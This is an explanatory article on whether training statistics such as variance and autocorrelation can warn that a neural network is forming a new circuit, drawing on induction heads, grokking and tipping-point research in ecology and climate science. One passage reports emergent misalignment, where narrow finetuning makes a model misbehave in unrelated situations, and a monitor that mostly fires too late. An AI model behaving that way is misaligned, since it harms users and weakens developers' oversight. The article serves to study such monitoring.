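# Can training statistics give early warning that a neural network is forming a new circuit?

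## What would it mean to get advance notice of a new circuit?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over thousands or millions of small steps until the function does its job well. Most of the improvement is gradual, but some abilities appear within a short stretch of training, when a specialised part of the network, called a circuit, forms. An early-warning indicator would be a statistic, recorded during training, that changes before such an ability appears.

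With advance notice of a new circuit, a developer could test harder around the expected date, change the training data, or stop training. A company that tests a model only once it is finished may find a dangerous ability after it has already paid for the training. It could also test half-trained copies, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, point out that if a little more training can bring a new ability, a test that finds nothing dangerous halfway through offers limited assurance about the final model.

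### How training works

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69. The loss curve in a training log shows the average loss over many tokens, plotted against training time.

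At each step, the training program draws a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch, and computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss on that sample fastest. It then moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the minibatch loss

A different minibatch would have given a slightly different gradient, so the weights jitter along their path even when the trend is smooth. This jitter makes a loss curve harder to read, but indicators borrowed from ecology and climate science depend on it. They are used to detect critical slowing down, in which a system recovers ever more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state loses stability. The training program also periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers who study how abilities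 arise mostly examine a run's checkpoints one after another.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running record, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position it can draw on, and copies information mostly from the positions where the two match best. This is called attending to those positions. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out one identifiable computation. Most of what is known about early warning comes from two circuits.

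### The induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that continues repeated sequences. For example, if a text has A at position 1, B at position 2, and A again at position 10, the circuit predicts that B comes next.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At position 2, it adds to the running record that the preceding token was A. In a later layer, at position 10, an induction head computes a query from the current token, A, that matches any position whose record contains "preceded by A". Position 2 matches, so the head attends there and copies its token, B, which raises the probability of B. The same two steps lead the model to predict "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". They work for any A and B, including in strings of random tokens, which Olsson and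 colleagues used to test whether a head counts as an induction head.

The circuit needs its parts in the right order, because an induction head can't find a match until an earlier layer has recorded which token came before each position. Transformers with a single layer never formed induction heads. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key blended the current token with the one before it, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability to do induction, and deeper models gained it sooner.

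The circuit became famous for its timing. The team measured how much a model gains from a long context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Early in training, the gain was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. In small attention-only models, removing the heads removed nearly all of the gain, which is strong evidence of a causal link. For the largest models the evidence was correlational, and with only about 15 checkpoints per run, two events can look simultaneous when they are not.

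### Grokking

The other case comes from arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on half the entries in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, then tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect before 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Grokking is generalisation that comes long after the network has fitted its training data.

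Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what was going on inside such a network. Theirs learned addition modulo 113, which is addition on a clock with 113 hours: 100 plus 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers. Test accuracy lay low for some 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and then climbed to nearly 100%. The finished network turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and reads off the result, and it does so at five different frequencies at once. For every candidate answer c it computes a sum of terms of the form

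cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113 and k takes five different values.

When c is the right answer every cosine equals 1 and the terms add up. For wrong answers they largely cancel.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much of the circuit was present at earlier checkpoints. They deleted everything except those frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss of what remained. They also deleted only those frequencies, to see how far the network still relied on memorised answers. The run had three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised. From 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit grew, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, so for about 8,000 epochs the test curve showed no sign of it. Test performance jumped only in the third phase, from 9,400 to 14,000, as the memorised solution faded away.

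That is encouraging for early warning, but it comes from an unusual setting. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that grokking mostly appears on small algorithmic datasets, that it weakens as the dataset grows, and that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic conditions had failed. Grokking is convenient to study but not necessarily typical of how neural networks learn.

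### Why the loss curve can miss an arrival

A small bump appeared in the loss curve when induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues took this as a sign that the change was broad, because the curve averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely affect it.

A simple formula in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the point. Suppose a model picks up separate skills, and skill i is needed for a fraction p_i of the data. Then, roughly,

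loss at time s ≈ the sum of p_i over all skills not yet learned at s.

For example, if a skill matters for one token in 1,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, the average loss falls by 0.002. If the minibatch loss varies by 0.02 from one step to the next, that variation is ten times the size of the drop. The sum of thousands of such sudden drops, each at a different time, looks smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that if the frequencies of skills follow a power law and the model learns common skills before rare ones, the sum reproduces the smooth power-law decline of loss that developers see in practice. They tested this on toy data and found only tentative support in language models. Their account also treats skills as independent, a simplification that *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026)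 singles out as a weakness. This matters for early warning because the induction head depends on a simpler part.

Averaging also hides changes because improvements on some tokens cancel declines on others. Olsson and colleagues tracked individual tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* while induction heads formed. The model got much better at completing "Dursleys", which the passage repeats, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

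Splitting up the loss can reveal changes that the overall curve hides. Barez and colleagues describe a method, POLCA, that groups training examples whose losses move together. The groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly at identifiable points, even though the overall curve showed no matching change. However, a sudden drop in one group's loss does not prove that a single circuit formed, because several partial acquisitions could produce the same drop (*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, 2026).

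### Could the jumps come from the yardstick?

A well-known objection is that many sudden abilities are products of how researchers score models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) considers tasks where a model must get L tokens right in a row to earn any credit. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, its score is about p to the power L. On a five-token answer, if p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, so the graph shows a sudden gain even though the model improved steadily.

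On arithmetic problems, the apparent jumps in the GPT-3 family of models smoothed out when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent.

The objection is sound for the outputs of finished models of different sizes, but it does not settle what happens inside one model during training, where the evidence is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints with continuous scores, such as the probability given to the right answer, and performance still rose sharply once training loss fell below a certain level. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures shifted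 together during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) also examined internal activity. In Pythia-1B, an open model, accuracy on grammar tests rose from near 50%, which is guessing, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the model's internal activity changed markedly over the same period. This change looks more gradual on a logarithmic axis, where it spans a thirtyfold increase in training tokens, than on a linear one, where it falls within the first 1.4% of a run of 286 billion tokens.

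Some sharp transitions come from gradual changes inside the network. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and only their combined effect was abrupt. This is good news for forecasting, because an indicator only needs to track something that changes early. A smooth change may be more useful than a sudden one, because it can be extrapolated.

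### Four tasks that share a name

Papers in this area use "predict" and "early warning" for quite different achievements. The easiest is retrospective detection, in which the researcher finds the transition in saved checkpoints after the run is over. The grokking study is an example, although its measures moved thousands of epochs before test accuracy did. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so nobody could have computed those measures during the run. They wrote that they had no general way to tell in advance when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are still retrospective.

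A nowcast works during the run but detects a transition already under way. Lead time, the number of training steps between the alarm and the event, distinguishes it from a forecast. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different random seeds, and their induction ability arrived anywhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm that fired when the training loss fell below a well-chosen threshold ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability arrived, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst it fired 25 steps late, so the correlation alone would have made it look like a much better forecast than it was.

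Safety monitors can also fire only when the event occurs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm for emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow material makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Among the runs where both the alarm and the event occurred, 4 alarms came before the event, 16 coincided with it and 4 came after it, for a median lead of zero.

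A researcher can predict whether a network will gain an ability without being able to predict when. Howe cites work by Notsawo and colleagues, who used oscillations early in the loss curve to predict whether a network would grok. Such a claim means little without negative runs, in which the ability never appears, because if every run eventually groks, an alarm that always fires is always right. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs that set off the alarm.

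Forecasting when a circuit will form is the most demanding of the four. One approach is to predict the time from the run's settings. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal version of the task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. A rule like that predicts the same time for every run with the same settings. Predicting which of Howe's 30 runs would form the circuit first requires a signal from inside each run, and a partly built circuit is the obvious candidate. How much warning is enough depends on what the developer plans to do with it. Fifty steps is enough for a program that automatically saves an extra checkpoint, but hardly enough for a team that has to meet and decide whether to continue the run.

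## Why do variance and autocorrelation rise before some tipping points?

Searching for a partly built circuit requires some idea of what is about to form. Ecologists and climate scientists have a more general approach that needs only a record of a system's fluctuations. It applies to tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system shifts abruptly to a different state. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the case for this approach, with examples from lakes, fish stocks, ancient climates and epileptic seizures. Near many tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. A short calculation shows that, as recovery slows, the system's fluctuations should grow larger (higher variance) and each measurement should resemble the one before it more closely (higher lag-1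 autocorrelation).

### From slow recovery to larger fluctuations

Take a fish population that has settled at a steady size, and let x be its distance from that size. Random events such as a cold winter push it away, and births and deaths bring it back. The simplest equation for this is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

The first term pulls the system back towards its resting state in proportion to its displacement, and λ is the recovery rate. The second term is the noise. dW is a tiny random kick with variance dt, independent of all earlier kicks, and σ sets the size of the kicks.

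**Recovery time.** Without noise, the equation becomes dx/dt = −λx, with solution x(t) = x(0)·exp(−λt). After a time of 1/λ, about 37% of the original displacement remains, so 1/λ is the usual measure of recovery time. Many papers write the recovery rate as the leading eigenvalue, −λ, which rises to zero as λ falls to zero.

**Variance.** Call the variance V. Over a short time dt, the pull shrinks every displacement by the factor 1 − λdt. Variance depends on the square of the displacement, so it loses about 2λV dt. Meanwhile the kicks add σ² dt. The variance stops changing when the loss equals the gain, 2λV = σ², which gives

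V = σ²/(2λ)

Over an interval Δt, the initial displacement shrinks by the factor exp(−λΔt), and the noise added is independent of it. The covariance between measurements taken Δt apart is therefore exp(−λΔt) times the variance V. Dividing by V gives the autocorrelation, exp(−λΔt).

With σ = 1 and Δt = 1, the formulas give these values as the recovery rate falls:

| Recovery rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance | Autocorrelation |
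|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 0.95 |

The kicks are the same size in every row, but they add up to larger fluctuations in the lower rows because the system has not recovered from one kick when the next ones arrive.

The two indicators have different weaknesses. Variance depends on the noise as well as on the recovery rate. If σ doubles, the variance quadruples, even though the system is as stable as before. Autocorrelation does not change with σ. This is one reason Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, recommend combining several indicators.

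Autocorrelation depends instead on the time between measurements. The same fall in λ raises it from almost zero to 0.007 when measurements are 100 time units apart, and from 0.995 to 0.9995 when they are 0.01 units apart. Either change would be hard to see in real data. Measurement errors also lower the autocorrelation, because they vary randomly between readings.

### Why the recovery rate falls to zero

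So far λ has fallen only by assumption. The reason it falls in real systems lies in the kind of threshold they are approaching, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. The standard example of a tipping point is the fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Near it, after suitable rescaling, the system follows

dx/dt = u + x²

where u is an outside condition, such as the intensity of fishing, that slowly rises towards zero. While u is negative, the system can rest at two points, x = −√(−u) and x = +√(−u). The lower one is stable: after a small push, the system returns to it. The upper one is unstable and marks the edge of the basin of attraction, the range of states from which the system returns. The slope of u + x² at the stable point is −2√(−u), so the recovery rate is

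λ = 2√(−u)

As u approaches zero, the two points move closer together and the recovery rate falls to zero. At u = 0 they merge, and beyond that value no resting point exists, so x diverges.

The recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold, which affects how much warning to expect. If u starts at −1, the recovery rate is 2. It has halved by the time u reaches −0.25, three quarters of the way to the threshold. It has fallen tenfold, and variance has therefore risen tenfold, when u reaches −0.01, 99% of the way there. Recovery starts to slow far from the threshold, but most of the rise in variance happens close to it.

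Scheffer and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simulated population under harvesting. With light harvesting, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 0.016 and the autocorrelation 0.76. With harvesting close to the level that causes collapse, they were 0.091 and 0.90.

Recovery also slows before other bifurcations, including some that are not catastrophic. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out that in a transcritical bifurcation, two resting states swap stability and neither disappears. As a system approaches this kind of bifurcation, its recovery rate falls in direct proportion to the remaining distance. Slowing can even occur near thresholds where a system responds steeply to its conditions without any true bifurcation. Rising variance or autocorrelation is therefore evidence that some threshold is near,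 but it does not measure how large the change will be.

### The standard procedure

Testing for slowing in a real record takes several steps. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) used an early version on ancient climate records in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, and the 2012 guide turned it into a general recipe:

1. Cut off the record just before the jump, and make sure the measurements are evenly spaced.
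2. Detrend it. Subtract a smoothed version of the record, so that only the fluctuations around the trend remain.
3. Slide a window, typically half the length of the record, along these fluctuations. Compute the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation at each position.
4. Measure how consistently each indicator rises, using Kendall's τ. Compare every pair of window positions, subtract the number of pairs in which the indicator fell from the number in which it rose, and divide by the total number of pairs.
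5. Repeat the analysis on about 1,000 surrogate series, which are artificial records with similar statistical properties but no approaching transition. Count how many have a τ at least as high as the real one.

τ is 1 if the indicator always rose and −1 if it always fell. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 3 has five rising pairs and one falling pair, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Surrogates matter because neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so the indicator drifts smoothly and can easily rise for a long time by chance. The 2008 team made surrogates by drawing values at random from the real fluctuations, by generating series with the same mix of fast and slow variation, and by simulating a simple process with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. Autocorrelation had risen before all eight climate shifts they studied, but judging by the surrogates, about half of these trends could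 well be chance.

The 2012 guide tested the recipe on a simulated population that collapsed near step 970, after a long, slow increase in grazing. With a window of 485 steps, autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.944, and at most one in 1,000 surrogates had a trend at least as strong. The standard deviation also rose, but 7.3% of surrogates had a trend at least as strong, above the usual 5% cut-off. This was a clean case, in which the researchers knew a tipping point was coming.

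Several choices along the way can create or hide a trend:

- **Detrending too little.** A drifting average puts neighbouring measurements on the same side of the window's mean, which raises both indicators.
- **Detrending too much.** A smoothed curve that follows the data too closely removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal. In the 2012 tests, this turned some of the trends in standard deviation negative.
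- **Cutting too late.** If the record includes the start of the jump, autocorrelation rises because the jump has begun.
- **Filling gaps.** Interpolated points lie between their neighbours and resemble them. If one part of a record has more gaps than another, interpolation can produce a trend.
- **Picking the best settings.** The 2008 team noted that they could have obtained stronger trends by tailoring the window and the smoothing to each record. The 2012 guide therefore recommends repeating the analysis over many combinations, and its own tests used windows from 25% to 75% of the record.

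The recipe also relies on hindsight, because its first step requires the date of the jump. A live alarm has to make a new decision at each measurement, and each decision adds another chance of a false alarm. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) describes one remedy. The observation window grows one step at a time, and the alarm sounds when a test statistic first crosses a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by running the same monitoring on surrogate series, so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole period stayed at a chosen level.

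### Can variance alone give a date?

Kendall's τ cannot distinguish the approach to a tipping point from an ordinary upward trend. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows this with a simulated system that has no tipping point but whose variance grows linearly. Its average τ was 0.873, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 across seven simulated set-ups that were approaching a real transition. A high τ also gives no estimate of how far away the transition is.

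Masuda's method, TIPMOC, uses the shape of the rise instead. Near a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so the variance should grow as that distance to the power −1/2. For the other common bifurcations, the power is −1. TIPMOC fits the curve

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

to the variances measured so far, where u_c is the estimated tipping point, and γ, a and b are also estimated from the data. It fits a straight line to the same points and compares the two with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. An alarm sounds when the curve beats the line by a wide margin at three successive values of u.

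In 100 simulations of each of the seven set-ups, TIPMOC detected the coming transition in 93% to 100% of runs. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs of the system with steadily growing variance, or in 100 runs of a harvested population that changed smoothly. That is a good result, but the first test favoured TIPMOC because a straight line fits steadily growing variance so well. Neither test included noise that grew at an accelerating pace, which a curve might fit better than a line.

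The estimates of the tipping point were much less reliable. Masuda counted an estimate as close if its error was at most a tenth of the distance from the starting point to the true threshold. In a model of one harvested population, 91% of estimates were close, but only 21% were in a model of a consumer and its resource. Early alarms also tended to put the tipping point too early, so a user would have to trade lead time against accuracy. Masuda tested the method only in simulations, with 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of u. Clear evidence that variance follows the predicted curve in real data is still scarce.

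### Jumps with a different cause

The explanation so far assumes that a system jumps because its resting state loses stability. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this bifurcation-induced tipping and distinguishes it from jumps caused by noise and jumps caused by fast change. Variance and autocorrelation behave differently in each case, and in a basin that narrows they fall instead of rising.

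| Cause of the jump | Recovery rate beforehand | Variance and autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of stability | Falls towards zero | Both rise |
| A rare run of noise | Can stay constant | May show no trend |
| Conditions that change too fast | Can stay constant | May show no trend |
| A basin that narrows and steepens | Rises | Both fall |

**Noise** can eventually push a system out of a basin that never changes, when enough random kicks happen to go in the same direction. The recovery rate stays constant, so neither variance nor autocorrelation should rise beforehand. A researcher could estimate how often such escapes happen, but could not predict the next one from the fluctuations.

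Strong noise can sometimes produce a different warning sign. If a system has two stable states at once, the noise can push it back and forth between them, which ecologists call flickering. In a 10,000-step simulation in the 2012 guide, the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 as the population entered the collapsed state more often. It then fell because the population was spending most of its time there. Flickering can warn of a permanent shift, but not of the first temporary one.

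When conditions change fast, a system can tip because its resting state, though still stable, moves too quickly for the system to keep up. Ashwin and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the pull towards the resting state never weakens. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.5, the resting state moves at speed r, and the system tips if it falls more than 2 units behind. Unless it tips, the system settles r/0.5 units behind the resting state. At a speed of 0.9 the lag is 1.8 and the system keeps up, but at 1.1 the lag would be 2.2, so it tips. With weak noise, the autocorrelation between measurements one time unit apart is 0.61 at both speeds.

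*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) concludes that indicators based on slowing may fail for this kind of tipping. They do not always fail, as another example from Ashwin and colleagues shows. In that example, the pull weakens as the system falls behind, and the recovery rate is 2√(μ − r), where r is the speed and μ is its critical value. If the speed rose slowly towards μ, recovery would slow and the usual warning would appear, but a sudden increase would leave no time for it.

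A single large shock gives no warning of this kind either, because nothing weakens gradually beforehand.

**Steepening basins.** A system can also become more likely to tip while its fluctuations shrink, as Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) describe in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*. If the basin is a valley that narrows while its sides stay the same height, the sides become steeper. The system then returns to the bottom faster, but the edge is also closer.

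If the valley narrows by a factor of k, the recovery rate and the escape rate both rise by a factor of k². With k = 2, a recovery rate of 0.5 becomes 2. For σ = 1 and Δt = 1, variance falls from 1 to 0.25 and autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.14. Someone who knew only the standard theory would conclude that the system was becoming more stable, even though the typical escape time had fallen to a quarter of its earlier value.

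Titus and colleagues simulated a species that is losing territory and dies out if its population falls below a critical size. Variance and autocorrelation both dropped by more than half, yet all 5,000 simulated populations died out within 871 units of time. But a falling trend is no more reliable as a general alarm than a rising one. If the valley deepens as it narrows, the system may really be getting safer. If it flattens as it narrows, the two effects can cancel, leaving no trend in the record before the jump.

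### When a real loss of stability stays hidden

A system can lose stability without a rise in variance or autocorrelation. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) explains that the theory applies only when three timescales are well separated. The noise must fluctuate much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than conditions change. Otherwise, the fluctuations do not settle into the pattern that the formulas describe. The second requirement becomes harder to meet near the threshold, because the recovery time grows without limit while the time left before the threshold shrinks.

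In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), Pavithran and Sujith heated a wire mesh inside an air-filled duct. Loud, self-sustaining oscillations begin in this setup once the heating power passes a threshold. The faster they raised the voltage, the shorter the warning time, and at the fastest speeds it could be too short for any corrective action. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations began, but variance rose only at about the time they started, even though the simple theory predicts that both should rise beforehand.

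Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, measured recovery directly by briefly disturbing a laser and timing its response. When they held the power steady, the response to the shortest disturbances lasted longest exactly at the threshold where the laser switches on. When they raised the power quickly, the slowest response came after the threshold, at about the moment the laser started to emit. At that speed, the peak in recovery time can indicate that emission is starting but gives no advance warning.

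The choice of what to measure can also hide the signal. In a system with many variables, often only one direction of movement loses stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider a measurement that mixes this critical direction with a stable one, so its variance is the sum of the two contributions. For example, if the critical direction contributes 1 and the stable direction 100, a tenfold rise in the critical part raises the total from 101 to 110, or by 9%. The signal eventually dominates unless the measurement misses the critical direction altogether, but perhaps only when the threshold is very close. Treating the mixture as a measurement of the critical direction alone also makes the threshold seem further away than it is. Marconi and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem. Earlier attempts to measure slowing in a laser had failed because the experimenters disturbed the pump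 power. Below the threshold, pump power has no effect on the light intensity, which is the variable that slows down.

Tipping points can also be harder to predict when one system triggers another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) examines an upstream system that influences a downstream one. In some cases, the upstream system showed usable warning signs before its own tipping point, but the downstream system showed none.

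## How reliable have these indicators been in other sciences?

Variance and autocorrelation have risen before real tipping points, most clearly where experimenters controlled the conditions. Elsewhere these indicators have been much less reliable, failing to rise before some transitions and rising when none followed.

### Successes in controlled experiments

In the best-known field test, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to push a lake's food web into a different state. Small fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The team added 42 more during 2008 and 2009. The bass bred, the small fish declined, and by August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass already dominated. The neighbouring lake served as a control because it had the same weather and the team measured both lakes in the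 same way.

The team tracked chlorophyll, which shows how much algae the water contains, and computed the indicators over a rolling 28-day window. In 2009 and early 2010, variance was at times much higher than in the control lake, and autocorrelation stayed close to 1 for weeks. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This was a success, but the shift had already begun, and the team did not test whether it was still reversible. The experiment also covered only one manipulated lake, in conditions that Carpenter and colleagues describe as ideal for detection, with slow change, frequent measurements and a control.

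Physicists can repeat a test far more often. Marconi and colleagues disturbed a laser and timed its response, using a sequence of 100 disturbances because single responses varied so much. Disturbances lasting 1 microsecond gave no warning while the laser was still off. But with disturbances of 2.5 microseconds, the response time grew as the power approached the threshold, and peaked at 98% of the threshold power.

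Sometimes the warning is a fall in autocorrelation. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the past*, use recordings of clusters of chick heart cells that switch from a regular beat to an alternating one. Before the switch, variance rises but autocorrelation falls. A simple model explains why. Suppose each beat's deviation from normal is a times the previous deviation, plus noise of variance σ². Then

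autocorrelation = a, and variance = σ²/(1 − a²)

The coefficient a approaches 1 before a fold and −1 before a period-doubling bifurcation, where the system starts to alternate. It approaches −1 because each deviation nearly reverses the last. Variance grows in both cases, but an alarm set to detect rising autocorrelation would miss the period-doubling bifurcation.

### Missed transitions: seizures and clouds

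Epileptic seizures were among the first proposed examples of critical slowing down. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, tested the idea on 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, during which they had 105 seizures. At each of about 1,650 recording sites, the researchers compared the indicators in the four hours before seizures with those in the rest of the recording. They repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times to see how often chance would produce an equally strong result.

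About one site in seven passed this test, but at most of those sites the indicators suggested faster recovery before a seizure, the opposite of what the theory predicts. After the researchers allowed for uneven electrode placement, signs of slowing remained in only two or three patients, at 1–2% of their sites. Results were similar for shorter periods before the seizures. Both indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, so a rise over several hours may reflect the patient's sleep cycle. Wilkat and colleagues note that other methods have identified predictors of imminent seizures, so these results are evidence against the two statistics, and perhaps against the assumption that a seizure begins with a gradual loss of stability.

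The indicators did equally poorly on simulated clouds. Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, applied them to a model in which low cloud cover collapses as carbon dioxide increases. Autocorrelation did not trend upward in any of the model's five variables. Variance trended upward in only one, the fraction of the sky covered by cloud (Kendall's τ = 0.89). In two of the others, both indicators fell, with τ for variance at −0.83 and −0.69. Someone watching either of those two variables might have concluded that the clouds were becoming more stable.

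### False alarms: sea ice

*False alarms* (Wagner and Eisenman, 2015) describes the opposite error in a climate model used to study Arctic sea ice. As the simulated planet warms, summer ice shrinks to nothing at a steady pace, without a tipping point, yet the autocorrelation of the ice area rises markedly.

The cause is the heat capacity of the surface. Open ocean takes longer than ice to warm up or cool down, so temperatures return to normal more slowly as water replaces ice. In a simplified version of the model, the recovery time rises from about one year to five. By the formula in the previous section, the autocorrelation between successive years then rises from exp(−1), or 0.37, to exp(−1/5), or 0.82. The system slows down without losing stability. Variance falls to a fifth of its earlier value, because the same random burst of heat changes the temperature of water less than that of ice.

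Requiring both indicators to rise would have prevented this false alarm. The rule also works when the same model cools, because both indicators rise before a real tipping point, at which ice abruptly covers the whole planet. But Wagner and Eisenman also constructed a case in which the rule fails. As a planet cools, its heat loss responds less strongly to changes in temperature, so it returns to equilibrium more slowly. Variance and autocorrelation both rise, although no tipping point is physically reachable. Researchers therefore need to know why recovery is slowing to interpret the indicators.

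### Lakes under ordinary monitoring

The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* identifies shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the strongest reason to expect critical slowing down, so the indicators should work well there. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton records from nine lakes that scientists had monitored for years. Of these records, 44 led up to a critical transition and 242 did not. The team tried several ways of removing trends and seasonal cycles and kept the ones that gave the most correct predictions for the lakes that tipped, a choice that favoured the indicators.

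Most indicators did no better than chance. The standard sliding-window method, applied to one yearly record at a time, was right only 29% of the time. The best approach combined several records and used a window that grew as data arrived. It was right 71% of the time on yearly data and 59% on monthly data, but the 95% interval for the yearly result ran from 47% to 87%, which includes chance.

One reason may be that few of the abrupt changes were tipping points of the kind the theory describes. O'Brien and colleagues counted a change as a critical transition if plankton numbers jumped both over time and in response to a small change in conditions, and if the record showed two distinct states. Only the algae in two lakes and the animal plankton in two others met these criteria, though many other records contained sudden jumps. Nobody knew the equations governing the lakes, so these classifications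 were best guesses, and the indicators may sometimes have appeared wrong because a change was misclassified.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Much of the favourable evidence comes from records that researchers chose because a jump had occurred, including all eight climate records in the 2008 study by Dakos and colleagues. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings show that choosing records this way makes the indicators look more reliable than they are.

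The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from the courts. In a California trial in the 1960s, a mathematician testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The defendant matched it, and the court found him guilty. But in a large population someone else may match too, so the chance that a person who matches is innocent can be much higher than 1 in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968.

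Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept all conditions constant, so the indicators had nothing to detect. In 266 simulations, the population collapsed anyway, by chance. They cut off each of these records before the population crossed the critical size, then measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation. Both were more likely to rise than in a random sample of all the simulations.

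A stable population can collapse by chance, but only if a quick run of bad luck carries it far enough against the pull of its resting state. During that run, successive values resemble each other, which raises autocorrelation, and lie far from the average, which raises variance. Anyone who studied only the collapsed populations would therefore find apparent warnings in a system that was never losing stability.

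Boettiger and Hastings do not count these alarms as correct, even though the populations did collapse, because collapse was still unlikely when the alarm sounded. The pull back towards the healthy state was still strong. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found that any unusually large excursion from that state can produce the same pattern, whether or not a collapse follows. A fair test therefore has to include the excursions that ended in recovery.

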